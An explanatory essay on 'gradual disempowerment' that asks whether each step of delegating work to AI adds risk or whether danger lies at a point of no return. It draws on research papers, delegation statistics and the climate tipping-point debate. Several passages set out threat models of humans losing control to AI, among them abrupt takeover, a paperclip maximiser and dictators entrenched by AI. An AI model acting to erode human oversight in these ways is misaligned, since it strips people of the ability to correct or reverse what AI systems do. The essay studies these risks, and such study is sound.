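# Does each step of delegation to AI add risk, or is there a point of no return?

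## Delegation to AI and the gradual loss of human influence

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system work or decisions that people used to handle. An accountant delegates when she has an AI system draft a letter to a client, as does a ministry that lets one decide permit applications. Some researchers argue that with enough delegation across the economy, the state and culture, people could lose their influence over all three, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. In this debate, human influence means people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse what their economies, states and cultures do. A parliament that votes on budgets none of its members can follow has lost much of this influence, even though it still has the legal authority to vote.

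*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in its title and contrasted this gradual loss of influence with the abrupt AI takeovers that most earlier writing on AI catastrophe considered. The paper leaves open whether each further step of delegation adds to the danger, or whether the danger lies at some point of no return, before which people can still recover what they have lost.

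### What people delegate now

In the economy, delegation has gone especially far at the companies that build AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an internal study of the company that develops the Claude models, found that by August 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) were working six hours there for every hour that employees worked. That ratio counts only the agents that staff use interactively, and it measures the volume of work rather than authority. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. They have instead turned to building tools that help them monitor the agents, which means they also choose, knowingly or not, what will go unread.

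Delegation also comes in degrees, even within a single task. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared two ways of writing a blog post with Claude. In the ordinary chat products, the median post took 13 rounds of exchange between the person and the model. In Claude Code, a tool built for agents, the median session contained a single human instruction. The resulting posts may be similar, but the person using Claude Code has made far fewer of the choices that went into the post.

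The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious current plan for delegating government work to AI. It aims to move half of all federal operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), a French news digest. In August more than 100 federal officials met to set priorities and deadlines, and to begin drafting rules on which tasks an agent may take over. The plan is a target, and the digest gives no count of the tasks that agents already perform. In the United States, Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that federal agencies that use AI to write or repeal regulations will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. People can hardly contest a regulation if no one can explain the reasons for it.

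Music is an example of delegation to AI in culture. Wendel (2026), writing for the streaming service Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. These tracks draw only 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent attempts to collect royalties. People therefore still listen mostly to music made by people, although AI now supplies much of the new music. Listeners are poorly placed to notice if that changes. In a later survey for Deezer, Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while the company's own data showed that 57% of people did. Deezer has a commercial interest in the topic because it sells software that detects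 such music. It has also shown that a platform can still limit the role of AI-generated music, by keeping these tracks out of its recommendations, and it has promised users a switch that removes them from search results.

AI use is more modest across the wider economy. In the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that the share had reached about 40% among firms with 250 or more employees. But a firm counts as a user whether AI handles all its customer service or only checks one employee's spelling. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data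 on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries early in the year. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

### The argument in six claims

Why should anyone expect a loss of influence from this? Kulveit and colleagues build their case in six claims.

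1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
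4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems depend on each other, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse. Money buys political influence, for example, and political influence makes money.
6. If all of them drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive.

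Kulveit and colleagues describe that end state as an existential catastrophe, a term for an event that destroys humanity's long-term prospects for good.

The argument depends mostly on implicit control, which is also the least familiar idea in the list. In an invented example, a city housing office has forty caseworkers. Residents control the office explicitly when they elect the council that sets its rules. But the caseworkers live in the city too, and when a new rule puts a family on the street, they may bend it, complain to their manager, call a newspaper or resign. The manager has to take some notice because the office cannot open without them. This is implicit control, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. If the city replaces the caseworkers with AI agents, residents keep all their rights but lose this informal check. Elections also become less effective, because voters and councillors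 learned which rules were failing largely through the caseworkers.

Consumer spending works similarly. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money from wages. If wages become a small part of the economy, so does the spending of ordinary households, and producers have less reason to care what those households like. Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, which has put some limit on how harmful it could become to them. Kulveit and colleagues remark that this implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

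People could gradually lose influence to AI without anyone intending harm or any system malfunctioning, because each handover can make sense to whoever decides on it. A firm that keeps slower and more expensive human staff risks losing customers to one that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. So people might keep delegating even while many of them dislike where it leads.

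The argument has weaknesses. It starts from the premise that present institutions serve people fairly well, which anyone who has little say in them now will find too generous. The more someone doubts that premise, the less they will think there is to lose. Implicit control also has a mixed record. Human clerks and soldiers have staffed cruel institutions as well as decent ones, and an official who can bend a rule out of mercy can also bend it for a bribe. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that dependence on human cooperation limits how badly institutions can treat people in general, which is much easier to defend.

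Another objection is that accounts of gradual harm from AI assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes without stating it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this criticism of both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the work of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many lesser harms from AI accumulating where others foresee a single dire event. The point is fair, because implicit control disappears only if AI can replace most human work. Expectations on this vary widely. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues thought that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. Of the roughly 9,700 regular Claude users in Anthropic's survey, over a third expected AI to be capable of most or nearly all of their work tasks within one year. Those users are heavily weighted towards programmers and managers, and being able to do a worker's tasks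 is far from replacing the worker. The six claims describe what would follow from very capable AI, but they do not by themselves show how soon it will follow.

### Richer, with less say

People can become disempowered without apparent hardship. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment and discuss each in the economy, culture and the state.

In relative disempowerment, people have less influence but may be better off than ever. An economy run largely by AI systems could grow very fast and raise human incomes while people make a shrinking share of economic decisions. They would have less effect on what the economy builds, where it builds it, and which resources it uses up. A state could provide excellent services to citizens who have no real means of changing its policies, and culture could entertain people very well while they contribute little to it. In absolute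 disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs. Food, housing and energy go to uses that pay better than keeping humans alive, and people lack the money or political power to get them back.

The usual measures of progress would miss the relative form, because income, life expectancy and satisfaction with public services could all improve throughout. The relative form also leaves people exposed to the absolute one, since their welfare then depends on systems that they no longer steer and that may stop providing it. Whether prosperity without influence is itself a catastrophe is partly a question of values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, accepts that people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence, but counts this as permanent disempowerment only if no realistic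 means of restoring that influence remain. It also acknowledges that someone has to judge which forms of influence matter, and whose.

### Small steps and an irreversible loss

That further condition reveals a tension in the original paper. In much of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, writing of incremental AI development, the erosion of influence, and the "cumulative effect of many smaller shifts". This suggests that every shift does a little of the damage. Yet the outcome they warn of is an "effectively irreversible" loss. A loss can grow by degrees, but at any given time people either can or cannot get their influence back. If they can today and cannot in thirty years, they must lose that ability at some point in between.

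Kulveit and colleagues do not say when, or at what level of delegation, the loss of human influence would become irreversible. They list as open research problems whether there are thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and how to find them. A tipping point is a critical level at which a system's own feedback carries it into a different state. A loss that happens in small steps can still become irreversible, just as a walker can go down a slope one pace at a time until it is too steep to climb back up. The paper leaves open whether the danger is spread across all the steps or comes mostly at one point.

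Later writers have taken up the idea of gradual loss, the search for thresholds, or both. *Why do we need social singularity?* says the threat in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario comes about incrementally. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) again makes finding thresholds a research priority, and warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already ceded their authority. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research organisation RAND, address both ideas. They argue that the danger lies in no single change appearing catastrophic, and they want organisations to check whether they could still restore human decision-making if necessary.

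One view is that every further step of delegation to AI makes the loss of human influence larger or more likely, so avoiding any step has some value. The other is that people can recover from any loss that occurs before a point of no return, so avoiding that point matters most.

If each step of delegation adds risk, the officials in the Emirates who are deciding which tasks an agent may take need to justify every task separately, however harmless it looks. If the danger lies at a point of no return, they could hand over many tasks quickly, provided they had some idea of where that point was and stayed well short of it. A firm faces a similar choice between slowing the replacement of its staff across the board and making sure above all that enough people remain who could take the work back. For a citizen whose assistant now picks the news or the music, the first view implies that this habit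 adds a small amount of risk. On the second view, it may make no difference unless many other people share it, and the citizen's effort may be better spent on getting a common limit adopted.

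## What "continuous" and "threshold" can mean

People who call the danger from delegation continuous mean that each increment of delegation adds to the expected harm or to the probability of catastrophe, so nobody can mark out a safe range in advance. This differs slightly from the mathematical sense, in which a continuous curve is one without jumps. A risk curve that stayed at zero until AI made 40% of a society's decisions and then climbed smoothly would be continuous in the mathematical sense, but it would leave plenty of room for harmless delegation. On the threshold framing, catastrophe lies at a critical level of delegation, and staying below that level matters most.

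The dispute over whether risk from delegation to AI is "continuous" or has a "threshold" mixes together four questions. A person can consistently answer "continuous" to one and "threshold" to another.

### Four separate questions

Let *d* be the share of a society's decisions that AI systems make, from 0 to 1. This measure is crude, since choosing a song and choosing to go to war each count as one decision, but it is enough to state the questions exactly.

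1. How does harm grow with delegation? Let *H(d)* be the harm that a society suffers at level *d*. Harm has a threshold if *H(d)* jumps at some critical level, or if it stays flat below that level and rises above it.
2. How does the probability of catastrophe grow? Let *P(d)* be the probability that catastrophe follows, sooner or later, if society settles at level *d*. The marginal risk of a further step of size *s* is *P(d + s) − P(d)*.
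3. Can people reverse the change? They can if they regain their old influence by bringing *d* back down and making whatever further effort is realistic. Some further effort may be necessary, because many systems show hysteresis: they fail to return to their old state when the cause merely goes back to its old level.
4. How quick is it? The answer is a number of years, from the beginning of the loss to its end.

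Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of the event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. In her example of the last, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice with an average liability of $500,000 gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. If a hospital moved the same AI system to cases with twice the liability, the expected cost would double to $10,000 while the probability of an error stayed at 1%. That step would add risk if "risk" means expected cost, but not if it means probability.

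Reversibility and speed also vary independently, so an abrupt loss can be reversible. On 6 May 2010, after a single large order set off a wave of automated selling, the leading US stock indices fell, wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded in less than half an hour. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats this Flash Crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control to AI, because the move to high-speed automated trading took years and the collapse took minutes.

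The death of a language is the opposite case. It can take three or four generations, as one family after another raises its children in a more useful language, and no single year stands out as especially bad. But once the last fluent speakers are dead, nobody can bring the language back unless someone has recorded it.

Harm can also grow steeply without any threshold. Suppose a ministry runs AI agents that pass work to one another, and mishaps arise when two agents misunderstand each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs, twenty form 190 and forty form 780. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the opportunities for a mishap, so each later agent adds far more risk than an early one, but there is no number of agents at which the risk suddenly jumps.

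Even enormous harm can be temporary. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tormented people in this century. They leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as from human extinction, but it would end. Greaves admits the case is unrealistic, but uses it to show why someone might want to make permanence part of the definition of existential catastrophe.

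The speed of change depends partly on how fast people choose to raise *d*. Even if harm rose evenly with delegation, a government that handed over half its work in two years, as the United Arab Emirates plans to, could put its citizens through a sudden change. A society that had crossed a threshold might take decades to feel the effects.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer realistically restore their influence, whether or not anyone notices at the time. It is easy to confuse with a tipping point, with the later moment when people feel the harm, and with a limit that policymakers set. The invented housing office with its forty caseworkers illustrates the differences.

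Suppose the city replaces the caseworkers with AI agents a few at a time. When fourteen remain, the hard cases overwhelm them. Some resign, and the extra load drives out the others, although the city had no plan to dismiss them. Fourteen is a tipping point because each departure then leads to the next. The city can still rehire the people who left or borrow staff from a neighbouring city. It passes the point of no return perhaps twenty years later, when the last people anywhere who could do the job and teach it have died.

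Residents may notice nothing even then. They feel the harm when the agents begin to turn away families who plainly qualify and the council discovers that nobody can take over the work. The council might also have set a policy benchmark at the outset by ruling that the office must always keep at least twenty caseworkers. It would have chosen twenty because that number leaves a margin and is easy to check, not because anything in particular happens at nineteen.

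A benchmark also depends on how much risk people will accept. *Target CO2* (Hansen et al., 2008) cites an analysis that put the long-term limit for carbon dioxide in the air at between 300 and 500 parts per million, given a 25% risk tolerance. A more cautious public would need a lower limit, even though the climate would be the same.

Whether a loss can be repaired also depends on how widespread it is. In the housing office example, one city can borrow caseworkers from another. If every city had the same loss, there would be no unaffected city to borrow from, and the loss might be beyond repair.

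Whether a loss is final depends on what counts as a "realistic" chance of recovery. Greaves considers a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. Recovery is still possible, but Greaves counts the dictatorship as an existential catastrophe because it moves so much probability from good futures to bad ones. If only physical impossibility counted, no loss would ever be final, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. So a point of no return is also a matter of probability. If the chance of recovery falls from 60% to 30%, then to 5% and to 1%, someone has to decide which chance is too low to count as realistic.

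*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a strict condition, that realistic means of restoration be permanently absent. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and even a limited period without control do not meet it. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what would prevent every form of recovery. For the same reason, the paper separates people's current level of influence from the probability that they have lost it permanently. The citizens of an occupied country, for example, may have almost no influence today but excellent prospects of regaining it.

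*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a weaker definition of a point of no return. Its "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which normal institutional processes cannot undo the erosion of human capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Past that point, rebuilding lost expertise would cost too much for any institution to do so rationally while competing with highly efficient AI systems. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions delegate, and how the losses spread across their layers. A society could therefore stop delegating and still cross the threshold a few years later because AI had kept improving.

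However, societies can also realistically act outside normal processes. Governments at war have rebuilt whole industries at costs they would never have accepted in peacetime. A society could therefore be past Sahoo's threshold and still short of the point of no return.

Sahoo's mathematical model doesn't establish the threshold either. In its central equation, human capacity shrinks by up to 8% a year, in proportion to the share of decisions that AI makes, and by another 9% if people leave their capacity unused. Capacity can't grow again in this equation, whether it starts high or low. The claim that institutions can recover on only one side of the threshold therefore rests on the argument about costs.

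Sahoo expects people to see the loss only once it is irreversible. Greaves describes such a case, in which dictators with powerful AI take over the world and make their rule permanent, but only their inner circle knows this. Everyone else still rationally hopes to overthrow them. If people later learn the truth, it will be terrible news, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. The date when people realise they have lost their influence is therefore poor evidence of when they lost it.

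### Where the main authors stand

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He means "a single decisive event", as opposed to several events that are bad when taken together. Kasirzadeh takes this as typical of conventional thinking about AI, which she sums up as the decisive hypothesis. It holds that existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is an imaginary superintelligent AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips by using up everything on Earth, including people.

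But a decisive event can have gradual causes. In the passage Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord calls the catastrophe "the point where we failed", and such a point could come at the end of a long decline. She also notes that Ord elsewhere describes climate change as a gradual process. His definition requires the loss to be irreversible, but it can develop quickly or slowly.

Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. The causes are continuous, since each disruption does some damage, although society may partly recover along the way. The outcome is threshold-like, because a weakened society can collapse from a shock that a healthy one would absorb.

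She illustrates the hypothesis with an invented scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, markets collapse, and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another too much to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

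Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even without the accumulated weakness, so it is hard to tell how much of the scenario's damage comes from that weakness. Kasirzadeh also doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. She describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. This explains how a collapse would spread without explaining why it would last. She refers to critical thresholds but gives no values for them. She says in a footnote that setting one would require risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular monitoring, and she leaves the evaluation of thresholds to other work.

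Banking is a real example of the same pattern. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who builds on Kasirzadeh's distinction, describes how banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Once reserves fell far enough, the whole system became vulnerable to a shock. The banking system survived the 2008 crisis with government help, so it had passed a tipping point but not a point of no return.

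In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) warns of a "slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy" but also describes a tipping point, after which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions because AI makes better ones. He imagines a non-hostile AI that looks after people the way a guardian looks after an adult whom a court has found unable to manage their own affairs.

Krook's tipping point is when AI starts to outperform humans, which would happen at different times for different tasks. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, so it may already have happened in driving. A long series of such points resembles gradual change more than a threshold. But Krook also describes a feedback loop in which people who stop making decisions get worse at making them, which gives them more reason to defer to AI. It is less clear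 whether this decline is irreversible. His most famous example of guardianship is that of the singer Britney Spears, which a court ended after 13 years. Krook needs to explain why humanity could not be released in a similar way, and the most obvious reason is that there would be no outside court to order it.

None of these papers estimates how the probability of catastrophe changes with each step of delegation. Sahoo comes closest to a timetable, with simulations in which human capacity reaches the threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as registers for contesting AI decisions. The model is deterministic, so it gives dates but not probabilities.

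### If no single decision ends human influence

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap, applies to delegation. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. By that reasoning, no amount of sand is ever a heap. Similarly, people have influence over their society when AI makes none of its decisions, and letting AI take over one more decision never seems to end that influence. By the same reasoning, people keep their influence even when AI makes every decision.

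That conclusion is absurd, so the middle premise must be wrong somewhere. But rejecting it seems to mean that one particular handover, perhaps of parking permits in a small town, ended human influence, which is also hard to believe. A critic of the threshold framing could conclude that there is no point of no return.

One reply is that decisions, unlike grains of sand, differ greatly in importance. Letting AI decide on parking permits changes little, but giving it the final say on who may amend the constitution could change a great deal, and that single step might be the point of no return. This reply doesn't solve the puzzle if every step is small.

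A more general reply is that a blurred boundary can still matter. Timothy Williamson argues that such a boundary has a sharp line that nobody can locate, while other philosophers argue that there is no sharp line. On either view, some cases are clear. Nobody can identify the second when day becomes night, but drivers still need headlights at midnight. Greaves accepts the same vagueness in the definitions of existential catastrophe she examines, which require the destruction of "a large fraction" of the future's expected value. She suggests 90% as the cut-off, adds that 50% would also be reasonable, and considers this looseness desirable because the concept is vague.

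The point of no return may likewise be a stretch of years. Suppose the chance of recovering human influence were 90% in 2040 and 1% in 2060. It would matter enormously whether people changed course before or after that stretch, but hardly at all which year within it they called the point of no return. The idea of a threshold can still be useful when it is this imprecise. It would be undermined if the chance of recovery fell evenly from the first step, because then no stretch would deserve special attention. The sorites paradox cannot show which of these is the case, since it applies equally to gradual and steep declines.

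A blurred boundary also differs from an unknown one. Surveyors can find a cliff edge hidden by fog, but research cannot find the exact second of nightfall because no such second exists.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn gave the puzzle a practical form in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device, with settings from 0 to 1,000, that sends an electric current through his body. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may try any settings. Then he must either stay where he was or move up one setting for $10,000, and he can never move down. Every step looks worth taking. At the top he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

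There is no critical setting, so the man would gain nothing by searching for one. Quinn's solution is for him to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will always look worthwhile. This stopping point is a policy benchmark, useful even though it matches no threshold in his body. Delegation is easier in that people can usually reverse the early steps, but harder in that no society can try 90% delegation for a week before deciding.

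Vredenburgh finds a similar trap in the precautionary principle, the idea that decision-makers should avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, she argues that a single deployment of AI will rarely trigger the principle, because it adds very little danger and may bring large benefits. Even close to the limit, one more deployment seems to make no difference, since the limit is probably vague. The principle would probably support caution if decision-makers judged all the deployments together, but it doesn't specify whether to judge them together or one at a time. The outcome will therefore depend on how far ahead decision-makers look, and their record on climate change makes Vredenburgh pessimistic that they will look far enough.

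## The climate dispute over tipping points and fractions of a degree

For about twenty years, climate scientists have warned both that warming could push ice sheets, forests and ocean currents past tipping points and that every fraction of a degree does harm. They disagree about how well these two messages fit together. The distinctions drawn in their dispute could be useful in the newer debate about delegating to AI, if delegation resembles warming in the relevant ways.

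### From a lecture to a temperature limit

*'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on American neighbourhoods. Morton Grodzins in the 1950s and Thomas Schelling in the 1970s described how white residents left a neighbourhood once its non-white share passed a certain level. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) made the idea famous, and climate researchers soon took it up. In a 2005 lecture James Hansen, later the lead author of *Target CO2*, spoke of "tipping points beyond which there is no redemption", according to the environmental news site Grist. He later told a state regulator that the emissions of a single coal plant in Iowa could push ice sheets past such a point. His testimony shows that a person can believe in a threshold and still worry about every increment.

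In 2007 Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber turned the idea into a rule that governments could use to discard any climate strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of reaching a tipping point. A year later Lenton and other colleagues listed the parts of the climate that might tip. They conceded that scientists had convincingly established few tipping points, but justified the list by pointing to the growing political demand for binding temperature targets.

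The limits that governments adopted have more mixed origins. European Union environment ministers endorsed 2 °C in 1996. Small island states, which rising seas could make uninhabitable, campaigned for 1.5 °C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C. Kopp and colleagues accept that concern about tipping points contributed to these limits, but attribute them largely to evidence of economic harm and the wish to protect vulnerable people. Both limits are policy benchmarks, and nobody had found a physical boundary at either temperature.

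### Sixteen thresholds and their ranges

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed evidence from past climates, observations and computer models in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, and shortlisted sixteen tipping points. They counted a change as a tipping point if it would sustain itself beyond some level of warming and have substantial effects. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster.

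Feedback tips a system only if it is strong enough. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe feedback with the equation Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t), where each round multiplies the previous change by a gain *g*. The system tips when conditions push *g* above 1. If *g* is 0.5, an initial change of 1 leads to a further 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If *g* is 1.1, each change is larger than the one before, and the process continues until something else stops it.

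Most climate feedbacks stay below that level. Arctic summer sea ice is an example. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, so melting causes more melting, but the exposed ocean also loses more heat. The ice has shrunk roughly in proportion to total emissions. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore reclassified it from a tipping point to a "threshold-free" feedback. The climate contains both kinds of system, so there is no general answer to whether climate harm is continuous or has thresholds.

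Their estimates for six of the sixteen show how widely the thresholds and timescales vary:

| Change | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8 to 3.0 °C | 10,000 years |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0 to 3.0 °C | 2,000 years |
| Die-off of warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0 to 2.0 °C | 10 years |
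| Collapse of deep mixing in the Labrador and Irminger Seas | 1.8 °C | 1.1 to 3.8 °C | 10 years |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0 to 6.0 °C | 100 years |
| Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C | 1.4 to 8.0 °C | 50 years |

The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, has the widest threshold range of all sixteen. In 2008 Lenton and colleagues put its threshold between 3.5 and 5.5 °C. Fourteen years of further research made that range more than three times as wide, which shows that more research does not always narrow an estimate, at least at first. One climate model produced a collapse at 1.4 to 1.9 °C and another at 2.2 to 2.5 °C, while most showed only a gradual decline. Many models also appear to overstate the circulation's stability.

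### The case against the term

Kopp and colleagues object that the term "tipping point" combines abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it takes many centuries. People could adapt to several metres of sea-level rise over that time far more easily than to the same rise within one century. Summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature, yet Kopp and colleagues find its decline neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Someone who hears that a system has a tipping point may assume all three traits when it has only one or two.

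Their objection to the idea of a critical level goes beyond uncertainty about where it lies. If a threshold exists, identical histories should cross it at the same place, even if nobody knows where that is. But in some climate models, chance fluctuations within the model make the Atlantic circulation collapse in some runs and survive in others with exactly the same greenhouse gas emissions. Better measurements could narrow the range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C, but not to a single temperature if chance affects the outcome.

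This matters for targets. If scientists knew that warming of exactly 1.50 °C would doom the ice sheets and the corals, Kopp and colleagues write, great efforts to stop at 1.49 °C might be justified, possibly even cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. But Armstrong McKay and colleagues found nothing physically special about 1.5 °C, although their paper's title singles out that figure. They found that the world might already have crossed some thresholds and becomes more likely to cross others as it warms.

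Interviews and surveys in 2017 nonetheless showed that participants in international climate negotiations often confused the negotiated limits with tipping points. Gilmore corrects this in a summary by Rutgers University: "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse."

### The replies

Lenton told Grist that the critics had misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term, and that readers might wrongly conclude that tipping points do not exist. The paper by Abrams and colleagues, which he co-wrote, gives a fuller answer. It counts a change as a tipping point only if it has self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. Persistence, which replaces irreversibility, means that the system will not return by itself, although people may be able to restore it with enough effort. A lake choked with algae can recover if people dig out the sediment or cut pollution far below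 the level that caused the algae, but an ice sheet that has tipped cannot be restored for millennia.

Abrams and colleagues accept that a single number is usually too simple. The Amazon might survive losing half its trees or collapse after losing a fifth, depending on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. They also describe tipping caused by random fluctuations or by change too fast for a system to keep up with. An ocean current that collapses in only some runs of a model can therefore still be a tipping system. This is a good defence of the concept, but it does little to help set targets, because a threshold that depends on four other conditions is even harder to write into a treaty. Abrams and colleagues themselves advise against fixating on precise prediction.

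In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) drop abruptness and irreversibility from the definition of tipping. They define it as a lasting change that is driven by self-amplifying feedback and out of proportion to its cause. They too criticise the "misleadingly binary picture" of a safe climate and a catastrophic one. They argue that tipping matters because the change comes from within the system, which makes it hard for people outside the system to stop or reverse.

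Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues (2025), who are among the scientists most closely associated with tipping points, also write in *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* that every fraction of a degree and every year above 1.5 °C matters. Both sides want faster emission cuts, and neither regards 1.5 °C as a safe level. They still disagree about whether some fractions of a degree matter more than others.

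In *Global warming*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Throp and Laybourn (2023) argue that "every degree counts" is imprecise because the degrees that trigger tipping points matter more than the rest. They would prefer targets that name the threats to avoid, such as particular tipping points or simultaneous harvest failures in several major farming regions. However, nobody knows exactly which degrees would trigger tipping points.

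Seven of the sixteen best estimates of tipping thresholds by Armstrong McKay and colleagues lie between 1.5 and 2.0 °C, and none lies between 4.0 and 6.3 °C. The ranges overlap so much that they rank the increments only roughly, but the estimates suggest that the half degree above 1.5 °C carries more tipping-point risk than some later ones. Throp and Laybourn are right that increments can differ in importance, but this doesn't make any of them safe.

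Coral reefs show that we may learn where a threshold is only after crossing it. In 2022, when the world had warmed by about 1.1 °C, the best estimate was that reefs would die off at 1.5 °C. By 2025 warming had reached about 1.4 °C and reefs were dying on an unprecedented scale. IFLScience's *Earth breaches its first climate tipping point* reports a new estimate of about 1.2 °C. A policy of stopping warming just short of 1.5 °C would therefore have failed to prevent the die-off.

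### Which losses return after an overshoot

Overshoot means passing a temperature limit and later coming back below it. The University of Hamburg's *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?* points out that the idea needs no physical threshold, because the Paris Agreement sets the limit. Overshoot also gives people a reason to keep cutting emissions after they have missed a target.

A short overshoot of a real threshold need not tip a system. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *ESD Ideas*, stress that tipping is not instantaneous, so the length of the overshoot matters. Slow systems can withstand longer overshoots. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might still escape collapse if warming returns below 1.5 °C soon enough, probably within decades. Corals die within about ten years, so an overshoot that an ice sheet would survive could destroy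 a reef.

Summer sea ice should grow back as the temperature falls, because its loss does not sustain itself. Greenland's ice sheet, by contrast, can persist in a climate too warm for it to form, an effect called hysteresis. It grows to its full extent only when warming is below about 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If it collapsed at 1.5 °C, a return to 1.4 °C would not restore it, and extinct species would not return at any temperature.

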